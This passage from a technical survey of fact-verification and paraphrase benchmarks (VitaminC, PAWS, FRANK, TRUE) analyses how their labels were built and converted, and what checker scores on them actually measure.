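The same reasoning applies to a model that relies on memorized facts. If one of those facts is that Toyota has sold far more than 3.5 million Prius cars, the model will accept the second claim in the table twice and reject the first twice, getting two of the four items right. This matters more for today's large language models than for the models of 2021, because they were trained on much more text and have probably memorized many of the Wikipedia sentences. A model that reads only the evidence does no better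 when there are two opposed claims, since each evidence sentence supports one and refutes the other.

The guarantee depends on keeping the pairs complete. Sampling single items from VitaminC, or dropping a label, can bring back some of the imbalance. The guarantee also doesn't cover shortcuts that use both texts. A checker could accept any claim that closely resembles the evidence, and it would be right about nearly all the supporting sentences and wrong about nearly all the refuting ones. Its accuracy would be close to 50%, but a checker that combines this shortcut with real comparison can still get a respectable score. For example, a checker that judges half of the pairs perfectly and gives the same answer to both versions in the other half is 75% accurate.

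A stricter score counts a pair as correct only if the checker is right about both versions. The checker in this example would get 50%, and a claim-only checker would get 0%.

### What training on the pairs changed

Schuster and colleagues mainly used ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT. In one test, they changed the evidence for FEVER claims so that the correct verdict also changed. ALBERT-base changed its verdict in 56% of these cases when trained on FEVER alone, and in 86% when trained on both FEVER and VitaminC.

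The first figure is more informative. It means that a model trained on the standard data for this task kept the same verdict in 44% of the cases where the evidence had reversed. The improvement to 86% is harder to interpret because VitaminC's synthetic part consists of FEVER claims with altered evidence, so the model had been trained on the kind of item it was tested on.

Tests on other datasets are better evidence that the model learned something more general. Schuster and colleagues report that training on VitaminC improved accuracy by 10% on adversarial fact verification, where people or programs design items to make models fail, and by 6% on adversarial NLI. The NLI result is more convincing because its items have nothing to do with FEVER. The fact-verification sets include the symmetric pairs from 2019, which have the same four-way design as VitaminC, and Triggers, which has only 186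 items, so a difference of ten percentage points is about 19 items.

These gains have made VitaminC popular as training data. *R2VC* (September 2026), a fact-checking system, is trained on VitaminC and uses FEVER as its main test. Several of the checkers tested on VitaminC were also trained on it. Schuster and colleagues defined other tasks for the dataset, such as marking the words in the evidence that matter for the verdict, rewriting a sentence to agree with a claim, and deciding whether an edit changed a fact. Researchers have tried the last task with a model trained on PAWS.

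### One sentence of evidence, one claim written by a person

VitaminC tests whether a checker detects a small change in a single sentence, often to a number. Schuster and colleagues classed 48% of the claims in a sample as quantitative. FRANK has no category for wrong numbers. It classes them as entity or circumstance errors, depending on where they appear in the sentence, so its scores don't show how well a checker handles numbers specifically.

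VitaminC is otherwise much narrower than FRANK. A checker never has to search a long article. If the Aldmoor article were a VitaminC item, the claim "The work will start in May" would come with only the sentence about March as evidence, without the details about the vote or the buses.

VitaminC's claims are short, and each has to make sense on its own, so most of FRANK's discourse errors can't occur in them. A checker also doesn't have to combine verdicts on several sentences.

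People wrote VitaminC's claims to be supported by one version of a sentence and not by the other. Summarization systems don't make errors in this way. Many of FRANK's incorrect summaries add something that the article never mentions. VitaminC's annotators looked for contradictions first and used the "not enough information" (NEI) label when they couldn't find one. A high score on VitaminC is therefore good evidence that a checker can detect a contradicted detail, but weaker evidence that it can detect an invented one.

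### Numerical edits in 2026

*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) gives the most recent detailed results on VitaminC's contrastive pairs. Aarnes and Setty had trained language models to detect altered numbers in claims and wanted to know whether the models would also detect altered numbers in evidence.

They started from VitaminC's test split and removed the synthetic pairs and all items labelled NEI. They kept an item only if the edit had changed a number in the evidence and the claim contained a quantity, such as a sum of money or a percentage. This left 11,887 items, including 5,227 contrastive pairs in which one version of the evidence supports the claim and the other refutes it.

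Of the items, 6,650 are supported and 5,237 refuted. The counts differ because the filter removed one item from some pairs, so a program that always answered "true" would now get 56% instead of 50%. If no item belongs to more than one pair, 1,423 supported items and only ten refuted ones have no partner, as one would expect if the missing partners were mostly labelled NEI (not enough information). Aarnes and Setty report both accuracy on single items and the stricter score for pairs.

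Aarnes and Setty report VitaminC results for only one model, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per parameter. They tested it without training it for the task and after training it on each of three datasets. The first was QuanTemp, a collection of real-world numerical claims with long evidence texts. They had altered its claims in six ways, for example by writing digits as words, turning a value into a range or replacing it with a random number. The second was a sample of 16,000 items from VitaminC's training split, and the third combined the other two.

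| Additional training | Accuracy | Both versions right | Refuting version accepted | Supporting version rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 91.0% | 84.3% | 8.4% | 8.8% |
| QuanTemp | 78.4% | 54.5% | 31.5% | 15.0% |
| QuanTemp, with a prompt about thresholds | 85.2% | 69.2% | 19.5% | 12.1% |
| VitaminC | 98.1% | 96.6% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| QuanTemp and VitaminC | 98.3% | 97.2% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

Training on altered claims made the model much worse at noticing altered evidence. It gave the same verdict for both versions in about 45% of pairs. These make up nearly all its failures, since it was wrong about both versions in only about 1% of pairs. The FEVER-trained ALBERT gave the same verdict twice in nearly the same share of pairs in 2021, although the items were different.

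Aarnes and Setty found a pattern in the pairs that only the QuanTemp-trained model got wrong. For example, the model accepted "grossed more than $25 million" when the evidence gave $24.9 million. It had apparently learned to check whether two numbers are close. This works for QuanTemp's altered claims, where the alteration moves the number away from the evidence, but not for claims that set a limit. VitaminC has many such claims because of the instruction not to copy values. A prompt explaining that closeness is not enough recovered about half of the loss in accuracy and in pair accuracy. Asking the model to extract and compare the quantities step by step made the results worse, and the model, which had been trained to give only verdicts, didn't produce the steps.

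The untrained model, a fairly small general one, is better than its score in the table. Aarnes and Setty counted 704 of its answers as errors because they gave no verdict in the required format, and these make up about two thirds of its errors. Of its readable answers on the numerical edits, 96.7% were correct, compared with 98.1% for the model trained on VitaminC. The unreadable answers may have come from harder items, so the true difference could be larger. The untrained model also wrote several hundred tokens of reasoning before each answer, which the trained models did not, and this probably helped.

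Scores this close to 100% leave little room for telling good current checkers apart on numerical edits in single sentences. Aarnes and Setty ran GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash only on QuanTemp, so their results don't show how the strongest models would do on these edits. When an alteration in QuanTemp made a true claim false, both models detected it in about 74% of cases, while Qwen3-8B, which was trained on QuanTemp, detected it in 97.7%. But one of the alterations replaces the number with "#" symbols, and the result is labelled false. GPT-5.4 Pro gave that label only 17% of the time, which is hardly a failure to compare numbers. It was right in 90% of cases when the alteration put in a random number.

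The VitaminC-trained model's 98% accuracy was also specific to VitaminC. The training and test items come from different Wikipedia pages, so the test sentences were new, but they and their claims were of the same kind as those in the training data. On QuanTemp, where the evidence has a median length of 535 words, compared with 26 in VitaminC, the model's accuracy was 80.9%, while the model trained on QuanTemp reached 97.5%. Training on both datasets gave about 98% on each.

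## PAWS: the same words with a different meaning

The edits in VitaminC mostly replace one detail with another, such as a sales figure. A typical PAWS non-paraphrase keeps all the words but swaps two words or phrases, so that "flights from New York to Florida" becomes "flights from Florida to New York". Zhang and colleagues built PAWS because existing training data did little to teach models to use word order. Quora Question Pairs, for example, contains about 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora. Only about 1,000 of these pairs have exactly the same words in both questions, and 80% of those are paraphrases. A model trained on this data can therefore treat identical words as proof of identical meaning and be wrong on only about 200 pairs.

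Zhang and colleagues therefore needed many pairs of sentences with nearly the same words, about half of them with different meanings. The sentences also had to be fluent, since a model could otherwise recognize the non-paraphrases by their bad grammar. The researchers combined a method that usually changes the meaning with one that usually keeps it.

### Word swapping

The swapping method starts with a real sentence from Quora or Wikipedia. A program tags each word with its part of speech and marks the names of people, places and organizations. The tags form a template, a row of slots that each accept only one kind of word. The program then fills the slots from left to right with the sentence's own words, using each word once. The template for "Flights from New York to Florida" has two slots for places, so the program can also produce "Flights from Florida to New York".

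Most ways of filling the slots give nonsense. "The bridge voted to close the council" has a noun in every noun slot, but nobody would write it. The program therefore uses beam search. A language model trained on a billion words scores the unfinished sentences, and after each slot the program keeps only the 100 best. At the end it takes the best sentence $s'$ that differs from the original $s$, and accepts it if

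$$\mathrm{LM}(s') \geq \mathrm{LM}(s) - 3,$$

where LM is the log-likelihood under the language model. If the logarithms are natural ones, the new sentence can be up to about 20 times less probable than the original. Zhang and colleagues chose the cut-off by hand. They also wrote rules that removed 99% of the swaps that merely reordered a list, such as "A and B" becoming "B and A".

Only about 3% of the candidates passed these filters. Annotators then read each new sentence without seeing its source, and accepted, corrected or rejected it. They rejected 2,710 of 50,000 sentences made from Wikipedia. Some of their corrections accidentally restored the source sentence, so about 8% of the corpus is pairs of identical sentences. The researchers left these in the training data but removed them from the test data.

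Swapping seldom preserves the meaning. Raters judged 88% of the Wikipedia swaps and 67% of the Quora swaps to be non-paraphrases.

### Back translation through German

The second method translates a sentence into German and back. One translation system produces five German versions, and another translates each into five English ones, which gives up to 25 candidates. Zhang and colleagues chose German because it led to more word reordering than other languages. They used this method only for Wikipedia because the translation systems handled Quora's questions poorly.

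A candidate had to keep most of the original words. The researchers counted how often each word occurs in each sentence and required the cosine similarity of the two sets of counts to be at least 0.9. The similarity is 1 if the words are the same.

PAWS measures reordering by drawing a line from each word in one sentence to the same word in the other. The inversion rate is the share of pairs of lines that cross. In the paper's example, six words match, so there are six lines and 15 pairs of lines. Nine of those pairs cross, which gives a rate of 9/15 = 0.6.

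A high crossing rate doesn't mean that the meaning has changed. In two examples from PAWS, the paraphrase has the higher rate. Moving "in 1953" to the front of "The team also toured in Australia in 1953" produces a paraphrase, and 11 of 28 pairs of lines cross, a rate of 0.39. Swapping the adjectives in "Can a bad person become good?" produces a different question, but only 5 of 15 pairs cross, a rate of 0.33.

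The researchers sampled the back translations so that at least half had an inversion rate above 0.02. The others may have almost no reordering and differ only in a word or two, such as "founded" for "formed". Raters judged 25,521 of the 26,897 back translations, or 94.9%, to be paraphrases.

### Five raters, and labels that no rater gave

Five people judged whether each pair was a paraphrase, taking about 24 seconds per judgement. On the Wikipedia swaps, individual raters agreed with the majority 94.7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues kept only pairs on which at least four raters agreed. They dropped a pair of questions about why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music and why 21st-century music is so different from 20th-century music, because three raters thought the meanings differed and two thought they were the same. FRANK's labels need only a two-to-one majority,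 so they include disputed cases of a kind that PAWS leaves out.

The researchers then combined the two methods. Suppose that $s_1$ is an original sentence, $s_2$ its swapped version and $s_1'$ its back translation. Raters have compared $s_1$ with each of the others, and logic often settles how $s_2$ and $s_1'$ compare:

- If both comparisons gave "paraphrase", $s_2$ and $s_1'$ are paraphrases.
- If exactly one did, they are not.
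- If neither did, the pair stays out, because two changes of meaning may or may not lead to the same result.

For example, "Flights to Florida from NYC" means the same as the original phrase, "Flights from New York to Florida", but the swapped phrase, "Flights from Florida to New York", doesn't. The swapped phrase is therefore not a paraphrase of "Flights to Florida from NYC" either. Zhang and colleagues applied the same reasoning to back translations of the swapped sentence.

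| Part of PAWS | Pairs | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 65,401 | 44.2% |
| Quora | 12,665 | 31.3% |
| Further Wikipedia swaps, for training only | 30,397 | 9.6% |

The Wikipedia part has 8,000 development pairs and 8,000 test pairs, and the rest are for training. Raters could have judged at most about 40,000 of its pairs directly (the 26,897 back translations and about 13,000 swaps), so at least 25,000 labels must come from the rules.

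### Whether the method of generation gives away the label

Most swaps change the meaning and most back translations keep it, so a model might learn to recognize how a pair was made instead of comparing meanings. If the Wikipedia part contains all the back translations, as the paper's description implies, they supply about 88% of its paraphrases. Almost all non-paraphrases involve a swapped sentence. As a rough estimate from the published counts, a program that reliably detected swaps and answered "non-paraphrase" when it found one and "paraphrase" otherwise would be right about 93% of the time.

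Zhang and colleagues used this regularity to label another 656,000 pairs without raters, assuming that every swap was a non-paraphrase and every back translation a paraphrase. Training first on these pairs and then on the human-labeled ones improved most of their models.

Detecting the swap is harder than the estimate implies. The researchers randomized the order of the two sentences in each pair, so position doesn't reveal which one is original. Swapping only reorders words, so a replaced word would suggest that a pair wasn't made by swapping, but pairs that combine a swap with a back translation can have both reordered and replaced words. In the version of PAWS that *TRUE* uses, average word overlap is almost the same for paraphrases (0.938) and non-paraphrases (0.934).

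Word order predicts the PAWS labels better than word overlap does. ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, averages 0.832 for paraphrases and 0.734 for non-paraphrases. Used as a checker, it has a ROC AUC of 82.2 on PAWS, compared with 51.1 for plain word overlap and 86.4 for a large NLI model trained to judge entailment. This is partly legitimate, because sentences with the same words in the same order do mean the same thing. But ROUGE-L does not identify who did what to whom, so a ROC AUC in the low 80s on PAWS is weak evidence that a checker can interpret sentence structure.

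### What the dataset showed in 2019

In the first results, BERT trained on Quora Question Pairs classified 90.5% of ordinary Quora pairs correctly, but only 33.5% of the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) reports nearly the same figures, 91.3% and 32.2%. BERT scored below the 50% expected from random guessing because it called almost every pair a paraphrase. Calling every pair a paraphrase would be right about 31% of the time if the test pairs have the same mix of labels as the Quora part of PAWS as a whole.

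Zhang and colleagues then added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data. BERT's accuracy on PAWS rose to 85.0% and its accuracy on ordinary Quora pairs didn't change. DIIN, a model with fewer than 1% of BERT's parameters, reached 83.8%. So the models were able to learn word order, but the Quora data hadn't required it.

The same training raised the score of a model that represented a sentence mainly by its words and pairs of adjacent words from 29.0% to 30.0%. On the Wikipedia part, this model reached 55.8%, the same score as always answering "non-paraphrase". BERT reached 90.4% there, and 91.9% after additional training on the 656,000 automatically labelled pairs. PAWS was therefore already fairly easy for a model trained on it in the year the dataset came out.

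DIIN scored higher on PAWS pairs from the same source as the PAWS pairs in its training data. Zhang and colleagues measured this with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is a different score from ROC AUC. With PAWS pairs from Quora in its training data, DIIN scored 77.8 on the Quora part and 70.5 on the Wikipedia part. With pairs from Wikipedia instead, it scored 92.9 on Wikipedia and 58.5 on Quora. The Wikipedia pairs came from both methods but the Quora pairs came only from swapping, so the difference may be due to the method as much as to the kind of sentence.

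### When a paraphrase label can stand in for a consistency label

Using PAWS to test factual consistency means treating one sentence as the source and the other as the generated text. *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods* (2009) defines paraphrases in logical terms as sentences that entail each other, so by this definition every paraphrase is consistent with its source. A non-paraphrase may be consistent too, since entailment may hold in only one direction. "The council voted to close the bridge" follows from the longer Aldmoor sentence, which also gives the day and the name of the bridge, but it isn't a paraphrase of it. *TRUE* acknowledges this problem but still includes PAWS, arguing that its non-paraphrases usually contradict each other. It uses only the Wikipedia pairs, which also avoids questions, since a question makes no claim for a source to support.

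#### Paraphrases that are not quite entailed

The PAWS raters judged whether two sentences were paraphrases, not whether one entailed the other. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (Nighojkar and Licato, 2021) in effect makes this point when it contrasts PAWS with its own definition of paraphrase as entailment in both directions. Judgements of the two relations can differ considerably. Annotators judged both for the sentence pairs in a corpus described in *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022). They found entailment in only one direction for 28% of the paraphrases, and in neither direction for 8%. If one sentence in each paraphrase pair were chosen at random as the source, the other would not follow from it in about 22% of the pairs.

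PAWS labels some pairs as paraphrases even though one sentence may not entail the other. In one pair, Katz moves to "New York City" in one sentence and "New York" in the other. "New York City" entails "New York", but a strict reader could say the reverse doesn't hold, because New York is also a state. Either sentence could be the source, because their order is random. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) gives a clearer example, in which "his twin Charles" became "his twin father Charles". PAWS labels the pair a paraphrase, but the paper relabels it inconsistent.

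Such cases are probably much rarer in PAWS than in the other corpus, because PAWS paraphrases stay so close to the original. *ParaFusion* (Jayawardena and Yapa, 2024) measured how similar paraphrases are to their source sentences in several datasets. With one of the similarity models, the average was 97% for PAWS, 90% for Quora Question Pairs and 87% for a collection of news sentences. PAWS paraphrases also had less varied sentence structure than those in any of the other datasets on two of the five measures used.

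This closeness in wording makes the positive labels more reliable but less informative. A checker can accept nearly all PAWS paraphrases and still reject a correct summary that is worded differently from its source. Nighojkar and Licato tested models on pairs of sentences that entail each other but are worded as differently as possible. Models trained on existing paraphrase data did barely better than chance.

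#### Non-paraphrases that are entailed anyway

The high word overlap rules out most omissions. A swapped sentence keeps all the words of the original, apart from any later corrections. Back translation can drop a few. If a sentence has $n$ words, all different, and its back translation only drops $k$ of them, the cosine similarity is $\sqrt{1-k/n}$, so the limit of 0.9 allows it to drop up to 19% of the words. For example, "The team also toured in Australia" would just pass as a paraphrase of the same sentence with "in 1953" included, with a similarity of 0.904.

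Translation systems don't often drop a date, though, and raters labelled only 1,376 back translations as non-paraphrases. That is under 4% of the roughly 36,500 non-paraphrases in the Wikipedia part, and many of these 1,376 presumably contain real errors rather than omissions. Combining back translations with swaps may add more omissions, but omissions can account for only a small share of the non-paraphrase labels.

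A sentence can entail a non-paraphrase that contains all the same words. For example, the invented sentence "In March the council closed the bridge and sold two buses" places both events in March, so it entails "The council closed the bridge and in March sold two buses", which dates only the sale. The swapping method would not produce this pair, because its template fixes the position of each kind of word, but back translation could.

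#### Neutral and contradictory swaps

*TRUE* claims that PAWS non-paraphrases "usually" contradict each other, which is a stronger claim than the paper needs and perhaps an overstatement. The table shows the effect of a swap on five statements. The first four are shortened from PAWS pairs, and the last is the phrase about flights rewritten as a statement.

| Original | After the swap | Relation |
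|---|---|---|
| The cars' body parts are similar but not interchangeable. | The parts are interchangeable but not similar. | contradiction |
| The *Taunton Castle* was in Rio on 1 August and in Penang on 31 October. | It was in Penang on 1 August and in Rio on 31 October. | contradiction |
| Tommy Lee produced the tracks and Michael Beinhorn played drums. | Beinhorn produced them and Lee played drums. | contradiction for most readers, although both men could have done both |
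| Jerry looks over Tom's shoulder and gets punched. | Tom looks over Jerry's shoulder and gets punched. | neutral, unless both describe the same moment |
| There are flights from New York to Florida. | There are flights from Florida to New York. | neutral |

The original doesn't entail the swapped version in any of these five cases, so "inconsistent" is the right label for all of them. But a checker that looks only for contradictions could correctly find none between the two statements about flights, accept the pair, and be marked wrong. PAWS doesn't label contradictions separately from pairs that only lack entailment, so its scores don't show how often this happens.

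### A model trained on PAWS and real factual edits

Schuster and colleagues tested whether the ability to recognize that two sentences differ in meaning carries over from PAWS to Wikipedia edits. They gave models a sentence before and after an edit and asked whether the edit had changed a fact. This task is nearly the same as the one in PAWS, since an edit that changes no fact should produce a paraphrase of the original sentence.

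An ALBERT model trained on PAWS had an F1 score of 93.4 (a combination of precision and recall) on the PAWS test set. The table shows how well this model and three other methods recognized factual edits.

| Method | Training data | ROC AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance (larger edits count as more likely factual) | none | 71.3 | 63.6 |
| ALBERT | PAWS | 72.2 | 60.5 |
| Average of word representations, edited words only | VitaminC | 79.9 | 68.6 |
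| ALBERT | VitaminC | 92.0 | 83.2 |

The model trained on PAWS did about as well as measuring the size of the edit, and slightly worse by F1. The same kind of model reached 92.0 after training on VitaminC, so the task was learnable. A method that used only the edited words, without their order, also did better than the PAWS-trained model.

Schuster and colleagues suspect that the cause is PAWS's scrambling of names, which differs from what Wikipedia editors do. PAWS's mix of two methods suggests a more specific explanation. Swapping moves words and usually changes the meaning, while back translation may replace a word with a synonym and usually preserves the meaning. A model trained on PAWS may therefore learn that moving names changes the meaning and replacing words doesn't. This is often wrong for Wikipedia edits. One edit changes a fact by replacing a number, raising Prius sales from 4.7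 to 5.264 million, while another leaves the facts unchanged and lists the recoveries from a disease after the deaths instead of before them. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

The result mainly concerns models trained on PAWS. A checker that wasn't trained on PAWS can't have learned its regularities, so a high score is better evidence of a general ability to follow sentence structure. But the non-paraphrases mostly test whether the checker detects the right words in the wrong roles, as when a summary says the buses will use the bridge until the ring road reopens. They hardly test whether it would detect that a summary had changed the day of the council's vote from Tuesday to Monday or added a repair bill of £4 million.

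## Turning three kinds of label into one

*TRUE* converted the different labels in FRANK, VitaminC and PAWS to a single label for the whole text, consistent or inconsistent, so that checkers could be compared on all three together. It did the same for eight other datasets. Later papers often report scores on the converted versions, so the meaning of those scores depends partly on the conversion rules.

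### The conversion rules

For FRANK, *TRUE* keeps the dataset's own rule: a majority vote decides each sentence, and a summary is consistent only if every sentence is. Suppose that a system wrote this summary of the Aldmoor article:

> Aldmoor's council voted to close the Mill Street bridge. The work will start in May. They will use the ring road until it reopens.

All three annotators accept the summary's first sentence. All three mark the date in the second as a circumstance error, since the article says March. Only one notices that "they" in the last sentence now seems to mean the council instead of the buses, so that sentence passes by two votes to one. On FRANK's own scale the summary gets 0.67, because two of its three sentences pass. After conversion it is labeled inconsistent, as is a summary with three invented sentences. The converted label no longer shows the number of errors,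 their location or type, or how the annotators voted.

The rule also makes longer summaries more likely to count as wrong. If each sentence had a 17% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, $1 - 0.83^3 = 43\%$ of three-sentence summaries would contain an error, which matches the actual figure for the CNN/DailyMail half of FRANK. The one-sentence XSum summaries are wrong 92% of the time. So an XSum sentence may be about five times as likely to be wrong as a CNN/DailyMail sentence, although the error rate per summary is only about twice as high.

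For VitaminC, "supported" becomes consistent, while "refuted" and "not enough information" (NEI) both become inconsistent. For example, suppose the evidence is the invented sentence "Toyota has sold 3.4 million Prius cars worldwide." The claim that Toyota has sold more than 3.5 million is refuted, and the claim that most of the cars went to buyers in Japan is NEI, so both become inconsistent.

The counts that Schuster and colleagues give for VitaminC's development split show how the merged class is made up: 22,528 refuted items and 9,042 NEI items, or 71% and 29%. This matters for the score that *TRUE* reports, ROC AUC, which is the probability that a checker scores a random consistent item above a random inconsistent one. On the merged data, it is a weighted average:

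$$\mathrm{AUC} = 0.71 \cdot \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{refuted}} + 0.29 \cdot \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{NEI}}$$

A checker could separate supported from refuted claims perfectly, do no better than chance on "not enough information" (NEI) claims, and still score about 86%. It would be useless for catching invented details, which are among the most common errors in real summaries.

Merging the labels preserves VitaminC's safeguard against checkers that ignore the evidence. Nearly every claim still appears once with each label, giving 31,484 supported items and 31,570 others, so a checker that read only the claim would have an AUC of about 50%. However, the conversion loses the link between the two items that share a claim. ROC AUC mostly compares items with different claims, so it doesn't measure how often a checker changes its verdict when the evidence changes.

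For PAWS, "paraphrase" becomes consistent and "non-paraphrase" becomes inconsistent. Raters would say that the invented sentences "The bridge closed in March and the library in May" and "The library closed in March and the bridge in May" differ in meaning, so the pair is inconsistent. PAWS had only two labels, so no category is lost, but a judgement about whether two sentences mean the same thing is now used as a judgement about whether one entails the other.

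Such a conversion is hard to undo, as Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024) found in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*. They were training a checker with three outputs (consistent, contradiction and no evidence), but some of their training datasets had only two labels, so they had to decide what the negative label meant in each. They chose "contradiction" for PAWS and "no evidence" for Quora Question Pairs. Under the PAWS rule, a statement that there are flights from Florida to New York contradicts a statement that there are flights from New York to Florida.

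### The datasets after conversion

The table compares the development splits, on which *TRUE* reports its main results. Lengths are averages and include punctuation marks.

| | FRANK | VitaminC | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source text | news article, 548 words | Wikipedia sentence, 28 words | sentence, 21 words |
| Checked text | summary, 41 words | claim, 13 words | sentence, 21 words |
| Who wrote the checked text | nine summarization systems | human annotators | a Wikipedia editor, a word-swapping program or a translation system |
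| What "inconsistent" means | at least one sentence has an error | the evidence refutes the claim or doesn't settle it | the two sentences differ in meaning |
| Items | 671 | 63,054 | 8,000 |
| Share consistent | 33.2% | 49.9% | 44.2% |

The entry on who wrote the PAWS sentences is vague because each pair is in random order, so the "generated" text may be the original Wikipedia sentence.

Four of the other eight datasets contain news summaries. SummEval has 1,600 from CNN/DailyMail, MNBM has the 2,500 from XSum that Maynez and colleagues labelled, and the two QAGS sets have 235 from CNN/DailyMail and 239 from XSum. BEGIN (836 items), Q² (1,088) and DialFact (8,689) pair conversational replies with the Wikipedia text that should support them. FEVER has 18,209 claims. The share of consistent items ranges from 10.2% in MNBM to 81.6% in SummEval.

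The datasets differ in how strictly they define "consistent". A SummEval summary counts as consistent only if all three expert annotators gave it the top rating of 5 for consistency, whereas in FRANK one dissenting annotator does not change the label. BEGIN counts a reply as inconsistent even if its only fault is being generic or off topic.

### Results in 2022

The two leading methods in *TRUE* both used T5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter language model. One was an NLI model trained on Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a dataset designed to be difficult for such models. The other was Q², a question-based checker that shares its name with a dataset made by the same researchers. The Q² checker uses an NLI model to compare the answer from the source with the answer from the generated text. The table gives the ROC AUC of both methods and of three simple measures of shared wording.

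| Method | FRANK | VitaminC | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of single words | 76.1 | 61.4 | 51.1 |
| BLEU (shared sequences of up to four words) | 78.0 | 59.6 | 77.3 |
| ROUGE-L (longest shared series of words) | 80.1 | 59.9 | 82.2 |
| Q² | 87.8 | 81.4 | 89.7 |
| NLI model trained on ANLI | 89.4 | 88.3 | 86.4 |

These results are old, and much stronger models are now available. The results are still useful because one team ran all the methods on the same items.

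The NLI model scored highest on VitaminC and Q² scored highest on PAWS. Both leads over the next-best checker were statistically significant, excluding SummaC's result on VitaminC because SummaC had been trained on that dataset. The order was the same on the test splits. On FRANK, the 1.6-point difference between the two methods could well be chance, since an AUC of 89 on 671 items with FRANK's mix of labels has a standard error of about 1.5 points by a standard approximation.

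Q²'s question-answering method suits swapped names, which may be why it did better on PAWS, though *TRUE* doesn't give a reason. One PAWS pair swaps the producer of some tracks with their drummer. The question "Who produced the tracks?" gets "Tommy Lee" from one sentence and "Michael Beinhorn" from the other, so the swap is easy to detect. Averaging the two methods' scores for each item gave 89.6 on FRANK, 90.3 on VitaminC and 90.5 on PAWS, each slightly higher than the better method scored alone.

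### How much shared wording explains

The NLI model's three scores are within three points of each other, but it beats the best simple measure by 27 points on VitaminC, 9 on FRANK and only 4 on PAWS.

On VitaminC, all three simple measures score about 60. The instruction not to copy exact values apparently worked, though not completely, since average word overlap is still 0.36 for consistent items and 0.29 for inconsistent ones. The NLI model must have used something other than the amount of shared wording.

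PAWS is designed to make word overlap useless, but BLEU and ROUGE-L do well on it because swapping two distant words breaks up many shared word sequences, while many of the paraphrases keep almost the original word order.

FRANK is the odd case, since plain word overlap scores 76.1 on it. This has little to do with errors. If a source has $a$ words, a summary has $b$ words and they share $m$, the overlap score is

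$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{a+b}.$$

A 20-word summary copied entirely from a 500-word article gets a word-overlap score of 0.08, and a 60-word one gets 0.21. Longer summaries therefore score higher whether or not they are accurate. In FRANK, the longer summaries come from CNN/DailyMail and are much more often consistent. A program that only recognized which half of FRANK a summary came from would have an AUC of about 76, the same as word overlap.

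The other summarization datasets in *TRUE* provide a check on this explanation, because each uses only one of the two news collections.

| Method | CNN/DailyMail only (SummEval, QAGS) | XSum only (MNBM, QAGS) | Both (FRANK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of single words | 61.4 and 63.8 | 46.2 and 51.1 | 76.1 |
| Q² | 78.8 and 83.5 | 68.7 and 70.9 | 87.8 |
| NLI model trained on ANLI | 80.5 and 82.1 | 77.9 and 83.8 | 89.4 |

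Word overlap is near chance on XSum and weak on CNN/DailyMail. The better checkers score higher on FRANK than on any dataset drawn from a single news collection, and Q² scores 17 to 19 points higher on FRANK than on the XSum sets. Differences in annotators and summarization systems may explain some of the gap. Still, a converted FRANK score in the high 80s probably overstates how well a checker separates good from bad summaries of the same kind.

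A low score for word overlap doesn't rule out other shortcuts. On FEVER, word overlap scores 51.8, but a model can often predict a claim's label from its wording alone.

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, trained a small neural network to predict human consistency labels from surface cues such as word overlap, then used it to sort summaries by difficulty. They counted a summary as "easy" if the network confidently got it right and "hard" if the network confidently got it wrong. All six checkers they tested did worse on the hard summaries. The older ones, including SummaC, dropped sharply, while MiniCheck and a prompted GPT-4o-mini dropped less. This suggests that checkers rely partly on the same cues as the network, but wrong human labels could also explain some of the drop. A summary with a wrong label is likely to end up in the hard group,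 where a good checker will seem to fail.

### Whether one label is enough

*TRUE* defends the single label mainly on practical grounds. Most datasets have no error categories, so a common format can't rely on them. A developer who wants to filter out unfaithful texts needs a yes or no for each one. *TRUE* also points to machine translation, where researchers adopted detailed error labels only after years of progress had made coarse ones insufficient, and argues that text generation was not yet factually consistent enough to need them. It doesn't oppose detailed labels, but asks anyone who collects them to provide a rule for converting them to a yes or no.

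Pagnoni and colleagues had argued the opposite a year earlier. They thought it was hard to give a reliable yes or no verdict on a whole summary, and cited earlier work in which crowd workers and experts often disagreed. They also noted that some errors matter more than others and that a text with many errors seems less factual than a text with one. A developer also can't tell from a single label what to fix.

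These positions conflict less than they seem to. Pagnoni and colleagues believe that asking for error categories made their annotators' yes or no decisions more objective, and the annotators' high agreement with an expert is consistent with this. That is a reason to collect detailed labels even if a benchmark will score only the converted ones. Detailed labels can be merged later, but splitting merged labels requires guesses like those of Wang and colleagues. The argument from machine translation is also weaker now, because summarization models make far fewer errors than they did in 2022.

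A more basic problem is that some sentences fit neither label. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied such sentences in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*. In one of their examples, an article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963, and the summary says that he won the Masters Tournament. The jacket goes to the winner, but the article doesn't explain this. A reader who knows golf will accept the summary, but others may not.

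Let $D$ be the document, $E$ knowledge about the world and $s$ the summary sentence. Ding and colleagues call a sentence "out-dependent" if

$$D \nvDash s \quad\text{but}\quad D \cup E \vDash s,$$

meaning that the document alone doesn't entail it but the document and outside knowledge together do. If even outside knowledge doesn't support the sentence, and the document doesn't contradict it, they call it "fabricated". They had two graduate students label 2,044 sentences from summaries by several language models, with web sources as proof for the out-dependent ones.

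| Category | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
| Supported by the document | 74% |
| Fabricated | 12% |
| Contradicting the document | about 3% |
| Out-dependent | 9% |
| Ambiguous wording, with different labels for different readings | under 1% |

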